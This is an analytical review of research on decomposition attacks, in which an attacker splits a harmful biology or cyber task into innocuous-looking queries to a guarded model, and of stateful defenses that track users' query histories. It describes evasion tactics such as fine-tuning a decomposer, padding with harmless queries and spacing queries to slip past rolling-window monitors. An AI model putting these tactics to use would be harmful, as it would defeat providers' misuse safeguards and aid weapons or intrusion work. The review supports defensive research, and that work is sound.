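# Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses: testing misuse safeguards against decomposition attacks

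## What is a decomposition attack, and why test defenses against it?

Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD) is a method for generating test questions that measure how much a guarded AI model helps an attacker who splits a harmful task into innocuous-looking queries. The questions also test whether the model's provider can catch such an attacker, and in particular whether a safeguard that tracks a user's earlier queries does better than one that evaluates each query alone. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University introduced BSD in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025). Their questions are multiple-choice, cover biology and cybersecurity, and are released only to researchers who apply for access.

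The paper first came out in June 2025, and its title has since changed. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, lists it for 2025 as *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. The authors most likely presented it at that year's workshop on *Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI*. An April 2026 revision has the new title and adds results on newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's figures below come from that revision.

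### Split, ask, combine

In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into smaller questions that each look harmless, asks a strong model those questions, and combines the answers into a solution to the original task. The strong model is capable but has safeguards, so it refuses directly harmful requests. The attacker uses a weak model, which is less capable but has no safeguards, to split the task and combine the answers.

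As a harmless example, suppose a museum runs a prize quiz and instructs its visitor chatbot not to solve it. One question is which painting in room 12 is older than the museum and was made by a left-handed artist. When a player asks the chatbot this question, it refuses. The player then uses a small model on a laptop, which has no information about the museum but can split the question into three: when the museum opened, when the paintings in room 12 were made, and which of their painters were left-handed. The chatbot answers all three because visitors ask such things every day, and the small model uses the answers to identify the painting.

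In symbols, the weak model W turns the task X into sub-tasks x₁ to xₙ, the strong model S answers each one, and W reads the answers y₁ to yₙ and produces the final answer Y:

X →(W) {x₁, …, xₙ} →(S) {y₁, …, yₙ} →(W) Y

In a decomposition attack, the strong model S never receives the harmful request X. A jailbreak, by contrast, disguises a harmful request to trick a model into answering what it would otherwise refuse, and a filter can learn to recognize these disguises. A decomposition attack needs no trick, so training the strong model to resist tricks does little to stop it.

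A stateless defense judges each query or conversation by itself, so it would let all three museum questions through. Each of those decisions would be correct, because only the combination of questions is evidence of cheating. A stateful defense judges a query together with earlier queries from other conversations, so it could detect that one visitor has asked, within ten minutes, for every fact the quiz question requires. But it could also mistake an art student asking the same questions for a cheater.

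Real decompositions are less clean than this example. Brown and colleagues report that strong models sometimes refuse the sub-questions too, because the weak model has left too much of the original purpose in them. A detector can use these traces of the original purpose.

### What the attacker and the defender can do

A threat model sets out what each side can do and what counts as a win. Brown and colleagues give the attacker moderate expertise in the field, a weak model and access to a strong one. The attacker runs the weak model on their own hardware, but it cannot do the harmful task alone. The attacker reaches the strong model through its provider's interface, and the provider can train the model to refuse, filter inputs and outputs, and log who asked what. The attacker wins by completing the task without detection. The provider wins if it flags the attacker or the attacker fails at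 the task, but it must also keep the model useful to everyone else, because otherwise the best defense would be to block every query.

The set-up depends on the provider's model being more capable than the attacker's. "Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses" cites an estimate that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed proprietary ones by at least six months, and work showing that modest fine-tuning removes open-weight models' refusals. If the gap closed, an attacker could do the whole task with their own model, and the strong model might add nothing. Brown and colleagues reply that a provider may still offer faster hardware or better tools than the attacker owns, and that two models of similar overall strength can be good at different things. They also suggest that a weak model can stand in for a human novice. This last reply looks the least convincing, because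 they call unguarded models imperfect substitutes for people and their experiments involve no human attackers.

The defense in the paper keeps each user's most suspicious past queries and judges them together. To run a defense like this, a provider must be able to link a user's queries across sessions to something stable, such as an account. An attacker who rotates among accounts breaks that link, a problem that *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) addresses.

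A defender has to catch attackers and avoid flagging honest users, so no single number is enough to evaluate a detector. Recall is the share of real attacks the detector flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The false positive rate is the share of benign cases it wrongly flags. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random benign one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

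A detector can have a good AUC even when most of the users it flags are honest. Suppose 10 of a provider's 1,000 users are attackers, and a detector flags 9 of them along with 99 honest users. Its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 10%, but its precision is only 9 out of 108, or about 8%. Eleven of every twelve flagged users did nothing wrong. If attackers were rarer, precision would fall further while AUC stayed the same, so a provider can't tell from a good AUC how many innocent people it would lock out.

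### Misuse uplift, and why older tests could not measure it

The attacker's gain has its own measure. The misuse rate is the share of harmful test tasks that an attacker completes correctly under a given attack. Misuse uplift is that rate minus what the weak model achieves alone:

uplift(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

T is the set of test tasks, r_attack is the misuse rate with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the weak model's rate alone. In an invented example with 40 four-option questions, the weak model alone gets 10 right, or 25%, the rate expected from guessing. With the strong model's answers to its sub-questions, it gets 26 right, or 65%. The uplift is 65 − 25 = 40 percentage points. If the weak model had scored 60% alone, the same final score would mean an uplift of only 5 points, and most of the danger would come from the weak model itself.

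Brown and colleagues make two criticisms of earlier tests, and both follow from this subtraction. The first is that many of the tests are too easy. HarmBench is a widely used set of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, solves more than 90% of its tasks with minimal prompting. The uplift from the strong model must therefore be less than 10 percentage points.

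The other complaint is that strong models do not refuse the questions. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a 2024 set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. "Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses" reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two Anthropic models with strong safety training, answered more than 99.9% of the questions without refusing. An attacker has no reason to split up a question that the strong model will answer outright, and a test that never triggers a safeguard cannot show how to get around it.

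The 99.9% figure makes WMDP unsuitable for testing safeguards, at least for those two models. It doesn't count against WMDP as a test of knowledge, since WMDP deliberately uses questions that are close to dangerous information but not dangerous themselves. BSD therefore uses WMDP questions only as seeds for harder and more harmful ones, and keeps the new questions that weak models get wrong and a guarded model refuses.

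### Where the idea came from

*LLM Censorship* (2023) described the basic weakness two years before BSD. It introduced "Mosaic Prompts", in which a user requests harmless pieces of software in separate conversations and then assembles them into ransomware. It concluded that no filter can guarantee safety without severely limiting a model's usefulness. It recommended treating this weakness as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring, which is roughly BSD's approach.

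A user of Mosaic Prompts has to know how to fit the pieces together. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt used a second model to do this. In one experiment, they paired each of 100 programming problems with three security flaws and tried to produce working code that contained each flaw. They asked a strong model for the secure program without mentioning the flaw, then had a weak model add the flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded on 43% of the 300 tasks, as judged by GPT-4, while neither succeeded on much more than 3% alone. The gain varied with the weak model. Mistral 7B went from 24% alone to 50% with Opus, but Mixtral 8x7B only went from 25% to 31%. For other tasks, such as writing hacking scripts, the weak model also split up the task, and BSD uses this automated form.

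Brown and colleagues object that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do not refuse the example scripting tasks in Jones and colleagues' paper, and that the paper never compares decomposition with established jailbreaks. BSD includes both tasks that models refuse and that comparison. The objection about refusals does not apply to the earlier paper's security-flaw experiment, though, where Jones and colleagues checked that the Claude 3 models nearly always refused the direct request.

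A month after that paper, Glukhov, Han and colleagues approached the problem through information theory in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024). They held that a test should look at what the attacker has learned, whether or not any single answer was forbidden. In their set-up an attacking model questions a guarded one and then takes a multiple-choice question from WMDP. They record the probability it gives to the correct answer before and after, and define the leakage as

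leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

The first factor keeps trivial gains from counting for much. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is about 1.98 with natural logarithms. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, also a ninefold increase, the leakage is only about 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer.

On biology questions, with Mistral 7B as the attacker, decomposition had an average leakage of 0.95. PAIR, a jailbreak method in which one model keeps rewriting its prompt until the other complies, had an average of 0.43. Decomposition also triggered the safety filters less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15 for PAIR. On chemistry questions with the same attacker, decomposition's advantage in leakage was not statistically significant. Glukhov and colleagues also proved that any defense that caps this leakage must make the model somewhat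 less useful, including for honest users.

BSD makes the same before-and-after comparison of an attacker as this work, but Brown and colleagues reject WMDP for the reason already given. Glukhov and colleagues had partly anticipated the point. For the conference version, *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (2025), they kept only the 744 WMDP questions that at least one of two small classifier models flagged as unsafe. These added filters would have blocked the questions if the attacker had asked them directly, but going by the 99.9% figure, Claude itself would have answered nearly all of them. BSD requires a guarded model itself to refuse the question. It also tests whether a provider could recognise the attacker from a whole history of queries, whereas Glukhov and colleagues counted how often single exchanges set off a filter.

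### A case of fraudulent job applications

Brown and colleagues cite a case from OpenAI's February 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, to show that the threat is real. OpenAI had banned dozens of accounts whose operators appeared to be seeking jobs at Western companies under false identities, in a pattern resembling schemes linked to North Korea. The operators used OpenAI's models to write résumés and cover letters for specific listings, invent referees, and answer interview questions. After apparently getting hired, they used the models to do coding work and to come up with excuses for avoiding video calls. Many of these requests, taken individually, could have come from an honest applicant or employee.

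The case fits decomposition less well than "Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses" suggests. The paper quotes OpenAI's remark that an assessment would "require inputs from multiple stakeholders", and takes it as a hint that the operators had spread their queries over several accounts or regions. In OpenAI's report, the remark is about the scheme's impact, and the company could see only a small part of that impact. OpenAI does describe various accounts working on different stages of the fraud, but it does not report that anyone split up a request to get around a refusal.

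The revised BSD paper adds a closer match, a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The operators broke their intrusions into many requests that each looked plausible in isolation. Brown and colleagues note that Anthropic countered the campaign in part by identifying and banning the accounts involved.

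## How are the test questions made, and how much do attackers gain on them?

Cases like these show that attackers split up their work, but not how much the strong model contributed to the result. Measuring that contribution requires tasks with known answers. Each task must also be too hard for weak models, refused by a model with safeguards, and answerable by a strong model without them. Brown and colleagues found that hard mathematics problems and standard jailbreak requests yielded no questions that were both difficult enough and reliably refused.

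### From thousands of candidates to 50 questions

First, GPT-4.1 rewrites a WMDP question into a more dangerous one on the same topic. Three strong models that don't refuse such questions then answer it, and the pipeline keeps the question only if all three pick the same option, which becomes the official answer. Next, Claude 3.5 Sonnet must refuse the question. Finally, the weak models Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B try it, and the pipeline keeps it only if at least four of five runs give a wrong answer.

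For biology, GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 candidate questions. The agreement check left 4,042, the refusal check left 1,227, and the difficulty check left 50, or about 1% of the original pool. The difficulty check removed 96% of the questions that reached it. The weak models could evidently answer most of the questions Claude refused, because if they had been guessing among four options, well over half of the 1,227 should have survived.

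The paper's appendix gives a different account, with 7,500 candidates in three rounds. The first 3,000 yielded 15 questions. Another 2,000, on ten topics the first round had missed, yielded 26, and the final 2,500 yielded 16. Brown and colleagues then dropped the seven most repetitive questions, which again leaves 50. They don't explain why the starting totals differ.

They also made 15 cybersecurity questions in the same way. In one example, the WMDP question is about what a known piece of spyware can do, and the new question is about building and hiding malicious software. The code for the attacks and defenses is public, but researchers must apply for the questions, describe their work and how they will store the data, and promise not to share it.

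To check that the biology questions are hard because they require knowledge of biology, Brown and colleagues tested ten models that rarely refuse on several sets of biology questions, including LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks such as planning a cloning experiment. They combined each model's scores into one number for overall ability, using the combination that best separates the models. The rank correlation between this number and BSD scores was 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. For WMDP's biology questions it was only 0.11. Ten models is a small sample, but a gap this wide is good evidence that BSD scores depend on knowing biology. It doesn't show that the questions are dangerous, because the pipeline judges that only by whether Claude refuses.

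### Misuse rates under attack

Brown and colleagues compared decomposition with four jailbreaks on the 50 biology questions. Three of the jailbreaks rely on a single message, and the fourth, Crescendo, builds up to the request over several turns. Every attack could call the strong model up to twelve times per question. Qwen2.5-7B was the weak model. The table gives the misuse rate for the best of the four jailbreaks and for the paper's improved version of decomposition.

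| Strong model | Best jailbreak | Improved decomposition | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.7% | 50.6% | +31.9 |
| o3 | 56.7% | 68.8% | +12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 74.0% | +3.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.7% | 46.0% | −0.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3% | 65.6% | −1.7 |
| o3-mini | 86.1% | 81.2% | −4.9 |
| o1-preview | 76.0% | 64.0% | −12.0 |

Decomposition clearly beats the best jailbreak on GPT-5 and fairly clearly beats it on o3. On the other models it is level with the best jailbreak or behind it. Brown and colleagues write that decomposition is the strongest attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a jailbreak is slightly ahead in their own table. That gap is smaller than one question out of 50, or two percentage points. On a set this small, the standard error of a rate near 50% is about seven points. The GPT-5 lead is far larger than that, but the GPT-4o lead could easily be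 chance.

An attacker who puts the questions to GPT-5 directly gets only 1.3% right, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. With a decomposition attack, the score rises to 50.6%. The misuse uplift from GPT-5 is about 25 points, measured against Qwen2.5-7B alone, which scores close to 25%. The 1.3% score is too low a baseline because an attacker who receives a refusal can still guess.

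The comparison also seems to put the jailbreaks at a disadvantage, although Brown and colleagues don't discuss this. For three of the four jailbreaks, including the one that did best against o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they disguised only the question and left the answer options unchanged. Dangerous content in the options could therefore still reach a guarded model undisguised. Decomposition sends the strong model newly written sub-questions, which can leave that content out. This difference in format may explain some of decomposition's lead on GPT-5 and o3.

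### What the gains depend on

The gains on BSD came from the strong model's answers, rather than from the weak model thinking better when a hard question is broken into steps. Brown and colleagues tested this by varying the number of sub-questions, with Mixtral-8x22B as the weak model and GPT-4.1 as the strong one. Accuracy rose steadily with more sub-questions when GPT-4.1 answered them, but not when Mixtral answered its own. On WMDP, where the strong model answers openly, decomposition was less accurate than asking that model the question directly.

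The strong model's refusals limit the attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 42.0% of the sub-questions it received, and GPT-5 answered 48.3%, so even safeguards that judge each query alone blocked more than half of them. The attack on GPT-5 still reached 50.6%, which suggests that an attacker whose sub-questions revealed less about their purpose would do better.

Brown and colleagues improved the decomposition attack by fine-tuning the small model that writes the sub-questions, using examples that a stronger model had produced from harmless exam questions. Because the examples were harmless, the stronger model had no reason to refuse to write them. The misuse rate rose from 52.0% to 68.8% on o3, from 52.8% to 65.6% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 41.6% to 46.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It fell slightly on o3-mini, which mostly answers the original questions anyway. The fine-tuned model was no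 better at answering BSD questions without a strong model's help, scoring 31.2% with six sub-questions compared with 29.2% before, so it had learned to write better sub-questions rather than learning more biology.

An attacker can also combine the two methods and jailbreak only the sub-questions that the strong model refuses. Brown and colleagues tried this on 126 easier biology questions, using the small open model Llama 3.1 8B as the strong model. The misuse rate rose from 84% with decomposition alone to 87%. They expect the added jailbreaks to make the attacker easier to detect, so the extra three points may not be worth it.

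Brown and colleagues found only modest gains on their 15 cybersecurity questions, smaller than those in biology, partly because every model they tested refused the cybersecurity questions much less often. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which describes both sets as consistently refused. With only 15 questions, each one is worth almost seven percentage points, so the cybersecurity results support at most a tentative conclusion.

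### When the attacker's own model is better

Qwen2.5-7B is small enough to run on a good home computer, but an attacker can choose a much stronger model. The appendix repeats the biology test with larger open-weight models, six sub-questions per task and no fine-tuning. The table shows the misuse rate for three of these models, alone and with help from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Attacker's model | Alone | With GPT-5 | Uplift (points) | With Gemini 2.5 Pro | Uplift (points) |
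|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 34% | 71% | 37 | 81% | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 10 | 88% | 20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 | 85% | 12 |

Brown and colleagues say that refusals lower the scores of Llama and Kimi K2 when they work alone. Kimi K2, a fourth model, gained 33 points with Gemini. In the threat model, the attacker has already removed such refusals, so part of these two models' uplift would disappear if the attacker fine-tuned them first. The two Qwen models are closer to the situation that BSD is supposed to test, and GPT-5 added little or nothing to their scores.

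The zero gain for Qwen3-235B may be too low, however, because one of the three models that set the official answers was also a Qwen3 model. If related models tend to make the same choices, Qwen3-235B would match the answer key more often than its knowledge justifies, which would inflate its unaided score. This is an inference from the set-up, which Brown and colleagues do not examine. The zero also has an uncertainty of six points either way.

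An attacker who gains a smaller uplift can still be more dangerous. With GPT-5's help, Qwen2.5-72B answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.6% for the fine-tuned attack that used Qwen2.5-7B. But Qwen2.5-72B could already answer 68% alone, so a perfect defense around GPT-5 would have lowered its score by only ten points.

Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On its index of general capability, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Qwen3-235B scored 145.8. GPT-5 scored 150.0, which is within the margin of error of Kimi K2.6's score. An attacker can now download a model about as capable overall as the strongest OpenAI model in these experiments.

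In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns against applying this result to other capabilities, so we can't use it to determine the gap in biology. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months.

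Uplift is still possible when open models lag by only a few months, because a provider's newest model may have knowledge that no open model has. Gemini 2.5 Pro added 12 points to Qwen3-235B's score, although GPT-5 added none. But uplift figures go out of date quickly, and the original 50 questions are no longer hard for the models an attacker would choose now. Replacing them would mean rerunning the pipeline with current open models in the difficulty check. That could be expensive, since only 50 of 1,227 questions passed the check when it used Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B.

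Brown and colleagues point to the provider's better hardware and tools, which would help even an attacker who has the same model at home. In their example, the attacker's computer produces one token (roughly, a piece of a word) per second and the provider's produces 100, so a task that requires a long chain of reasoning could be practical only on the provider's system. The provider may also connect its model to search tools or private data that the attacker can't copy.

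The argument about speed looks weaker than the one about access to the provider's tools, because attackers can rent fast hardware. AISI calculated that a simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, at the developers' advertised prices. BSD doesn't measure the advantage from speed or tools, because its questions have no time limit and require no tools.

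### Do the questions measure misuse?

The pipeline's design raises several doubts about what a BSD score means. Those about the answer key, the choice of models and the answer options are inferences from the published method, and Brown and colleagues do not raise them.

No expert checked the official answers. Three strong models can make the same mistake, and the difficulty check would tend to keep the faulty question, because a weak model that chose the correct option would appear to fail. If the official answer were wrong for just 2% of the 1,227 questions that Claude refused, about 25 questions would be faulty, and in the worst case they would make up half of the final set. The real share is probably much lower, given the 0.94 correlation with biology ability. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro together also matched the official answer 88% of the time. Neither result rules out mistakes that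 strong models share, and having a few biologists review 50 questions would cost little.

Two of the models helped select the questions and were then used in the tests, which affects the results. Qwen2.5-7B helped decide which questions were too hard and then played the attacker, so its low score when working alone is partly a result of how the questions were chosen. Another weak model of similar size might have done better alone on the same questions, which would reduce the uplift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided what counted as refused and was then a target, so its high refusal rate on BSD is weak evidence about whether it is safer than the other models.

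Several of those other models often answer the questions directly. For o3-mini, a high misuse rate therefore mostly reflects weak refusals, and decomposition adds nothing. The figures for o3 are inconsistent. Brown and colleagues write that it refused over 90% of the questions, but their results also show it getting 31.3% right when asked directly. If refusals count as wrong, it could have got less than 10% right. Counting each refusal as a random guess could roughly explain o3's score, but then GPT-5 could not have scored 1.3%. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is unclear how often an attacker would need decomposition on o3.

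The multiple-choice format can also suppress refusals. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) tested two small models on WMDP questions with and without the answer options. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even when they usually refused the same question in open form. The main cause was the instruction to reply with a single letter. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused, this instruction cut the probability that it would start a refusal from about 0.5 to about 0.05.

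Epifantsev and colleagues did not test larger models, but if those models behave in the same way, Claude's willingness to answer 99.9% of WMDP may partly reflect the format. Models that answer BSD questions directly might also refuse a real attacker who asked them in open form. This would not count against the 50 questions, because Claude refused them despite a format that discourages refusal.

The answer options also give the attacker help that a real attacker wouldn't have, since one of the four is sure to be right. In BSD, the weak model has the options when it writes the sub-questions, and in one of the paper's examples each sub-question is about a different option. Some questions may be answerable without any sub-questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that three models could all answer 405 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions (32%) from the options alone. BSD's difficulty check should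 have removed most shortcuts that a small model can use, but a larger model might still use others. For all these reasons, the misuse rates probably overstate how well the same attack would work on an open-ended task.

Later benchmarks are closer to real use. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, including attacks based on decompositions that people had checked. The benchmark tests whether a monitor detects the harm in time, but does not measure uplift.

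BSD's uplift also measures only gains in answering questions about dangerous biology, and how much of those gains would carry over to a laboratory is unknown. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments up to 13 hours for computer-based tasks. Those with access to several leading models did substantially better than those with only the internet, and beat experts on several tests. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which tested novices on laboratory procedures, found a gap between models' benchmark scores and their practical value to beginners.

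## Do defenses that remember a user's past queries catch more attacks?

BSD also measures detection, because an attack that gets the right answer still fails if the provider notices it in time. To build this test, Brown and colleagues ran the same attacks on WMDP questions, which strong models answer freely, and on BSD questions, which they mostly refuse. A detector reads one of the resulting prompts and has to classify it as safe if it came from WMDP or harmful if it came from BSD.

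A clear strength of this labelling is that the same weak model produced the sub-questions on both sides, so a detector can't succeed just by recognizing the style of a decomposition. However, GPT-4.1 wrote the BSD questions but not the WMDP ones, so a detector trained on examples might still pick up differences in wording unrelated to harm.

The test is also a poor guide to how a detector would perform on ordinary traffic. Its "safe" prompts are about hazardous biology, while most people ask a chatbot about things like recipes or spreadsheets. A detector that confuses the test's safe and harmful prompts might almost never flag a recipe, so its error rates on this test are probably higher than they would be across all users. They may be closer to the error rates for biologists with legitimate questions.

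BSD also leaves out honest users who ask for the same thing as one step of an attack. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls these requests "matched controls" and separates them from ordinary background requests. BSD's safe prompts are neither, so they can't be used to measure how often a provider would flag a student who happens to ask one of the attacker's sub-questions.

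### Judging one query at a time

The stateless baseline is Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small open-weight model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. Its AUC is 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on decompositions, which is not much better than guessing. After Brown and colleagues trained it on 20% of the safe and harmful prompts, its AUC rose to 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on decompositions. This training gave the defender examples from the attacker's own model and subject, which a real provider could not count on having.

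These scores are consistent with a map of Llama-3-8B's internal activations, in which the jailbreak prompts lie near the refused BSD questions and most decompositions lie near the WMDP questions. Splitting a task into more sub-questions makes each one look more harmless. It also raised the attacker's accuracy in the earlier experiments, so the only downside for the attacker is having to send more queries.

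The attacker can also send harmless queries as padding. As harmful queries become rarer, the precision of the trained detector falls towards zero.

### Choosing which queries to remember

A stateful defense must fit a user's history into what a model can read at once. Brown and colleagues assume room for about 30 queries of 1,000 tokens each. If the user has sent only a few queries, the monitor can read them all, which works as long as at least a tenth of them are harmful. For a longer history, the defender must choose what to keep.

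A rolling window keeps the latest queries. The buffer defense instead scores each query separately and keeps the most suspicious ones, however old they are. It then gives these to a model in order of suspicion, together with the new query. If the model judges the user to be harmful, the provider refuses the user's further requests.

Suppose a user has sent 400 queries, and 4 of them, at random positions, belong to an attack. A window of the latest 30 queries contains none of the four 73% of the time, and two or more only 3% of the time. An attacker can keep any two from appearing in the window together by putting at least 30 harmless queries between them. The buffer keeps all four as long as at most 26 of the 396 harmless queries have higher suspicion scores than the lowest-scoring attack query.

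The buffer therefore depends on Brown and colleagues' stated assumption that individual harmful queries look more suspicious than most harmless ones. In this example, each of the four harmful queries has to outscore about 93% of the harmless ones to stay in the buffer. The trained Llama-Guard's AUC of 0.76 means a harmful decomposition outscores only 76% of them on average. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, about a third of the harmful queries would reach the top 30. The buffer would then hold 1.3 of the four on average, compared with 0.3 for the rolling window.

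That is a large improvement, but the monitor often still doesn't see a whole attack. The buffer would do better if the user's other queries were about spreadsheets, and worse if they were about virology. Since attackers choose which other queries to send, a provider should plan for ones on topics like virology.

To test the buffer, Brown and colleagues sampled harmful and benign users and drew between 10 and 400 past queries for each. With the trained Llama-Guard as the judge, remembering queries raised the AUC on decompositions only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Brown and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger model making better use of the queries it is given. Even with the buffer, decompositions remained harder to detect than jailbreaks.

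Some of the gain may come from having more evidence. A verdict on a user can draw on 30 queries, so several weak signals can add up even if the judge never detects how the queries are related. Comparing the buffer with a monitor that only averages the scores of the same 30 queries would separate the two effects.

### Reading the precision figures

The paper's appendix reports precision for decomposition attacks when the detector is set to catch 90% of harmful cases. Column labels in quotation marks are the paper's own.

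| Harmful share of queries | Precision, per query | "FPR", per query | Precision, buffer | "FPR", buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.156 | 0.844 | 0.187 | 0.813 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.015 | 0.985 | 0.130 | 0.870 |
| 1 in 400 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.139 | 0.861 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.174 | 0.826 |

The figures don't support Brown and colleagues' conclusion that the buffer "dramatically outperforms" judging each query alone, even though its precision looks almost nine times as high when 1 query in 100 is harmful.

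In every row, the column labelled FPR equals one minus the precision. It therefore appears to give the share of flags that are wrong, and not the false positive rate. If 0.985 were a real false positive rate, the per-query detector would flag harmless queries more often than harmful ones. The real rate f follows from the harmful share π, the recall r and the precision p:

f = π r (1 − p) / ((1 − π) p)

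For the per-query detector with 1 harmful query in 100, this gives 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.985 / (0.99 × 0.015), or about 60%, which is still far too high for a working product.

The same calculation isn't possible for the buffer, because it classifies users and the paper doesn't say what share of the sampled users were harmful. Its precision of 0.130 would mean a false positive rate of 6% if 1% of users were harmful, 32% if 5% were, and 67% if 10% were. The share can't have been above about 14%, because precision would then be higher than 0.130 even if the buffer flagged every benign user.

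So the two precision columns almost certainly have different base rates. Precision per query has to fall as harmful queries become rarer, however good the detector is. Precision per user need not fall if the share of harmful users stays the same. (If the buffer columns counted queries too, the buffer's real false positive rate would have to drop from 43% in the top row to 0.1% in the bottom row, so it would work best when it had the least evidence.)

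If the histories had at most 400 queries, as in the paper's description of the test, a harmful user in the bottom row would have sent 0.1 harmful queries on average, and about nine in ten "harmful" users would have sent none. No detector could catch 90% of such users without flagging nearly everybody, and its precision would then equal the share of harmful users in the sample. Precision is similar in the other rows and hardly changes when the required recall rises to 99%. Unless Brown and colleagues used longer histories here, these figures are no evidence that the buffer works when harmful queries are very rare.

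The AUC gains are better evidence, because AUC doesn't depend on how many of the sampled users are harmful. But Brown and colleagues report that padding with harmless queries still causes many more false positives in every detector they tried.

### When attackers are rare

Attackers make up a far smaller share of a provider's users than of any test sample. Suppose a provider has 1 million users, 100 of whom are attackers, and its detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The detector flags 90 attackers and 9,999 honest users, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one honest user in 11,000.

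Axelsson (1999) described this problem in computer security, arguing in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a system that detects break-ins. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.879, close to the buffer's 0.86. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. If 0.1% were attacks, the ratio would be about 250 to one. The mix of harmless cases mattered as much as the rarity of attacks, which is another reason not to apply BSD's error rates to everyday users.

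A defense with a good AUC may also perform poorly at the low false positive rates a provider needs. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) notes that deployed classifiers often need a false positive rate below 1%. In its tests, letting models reason before they answered improved their overall accuracy at detecting unsafe text but lowered their recall at low false positive rates. The buffer defense also has its judge reason about the stored queries, so its advantage could shrink at those rates. Recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less would be more useful to a provider than another AUC.

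*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to reporting this. Its detector compares each request with earlier ones from all users. It intercepted at least one request in more than 76% of attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. In the same test, a monitor with a fixed window of recent queries wrongly flagged more than 10% of benign requests. These results come from a different set of requests, so they don't show whether TwinGate performs better than the buffer.

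Even a 0.2% false positive rate adds up when the detector judges every request. If errors were independent, an honest user who made 400 requests would have about a 55% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Heavy users would be wrongly flagged most often, so a provider needs to know the false positive rate per user as well as per request.

### Block the user or review the case?

In the BSD design, a flag ends the user's access. In the invented example, this would lock out 9,999 honest users to stop 90 attackers. Human review would prevent most of the wrongful lockouts, but checking all 10,089 flagged users at ten minutes per history would take about 1,700 hours.

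Human review can be practical where incidents are more common. *ADR* (2026) describes a deployed system that monitors companies' AI agents and sends suspicious sessions to human analysts. The analysts judged 34% of the alerts to be true positives and 49% to be false. The other 17% were real detections without malicious intent, mostly caused by companies' own security testers. Automatic blocking would have interrupted legitimate work in about two thirds of the alerts. The most frequent true positives were exposed passwords and other credentials. These are much more common than attempts to build a biological weapon, so a provider looking for such attempts should expect a far smaller share of its flags to be correct.

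Review is also slow. The decomposition attacks on BSD used at most twelve queries per task, so an attacker could finish before anyone reviewed the case. A reasonable compromise would be to pause answers on the suspicious subject until someone has reviewed the case, while still answering the user's questions on other subjects. The provider could then require evidence beyond the detector's score before banning anyone permanently.

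### An early warning from image classifiers

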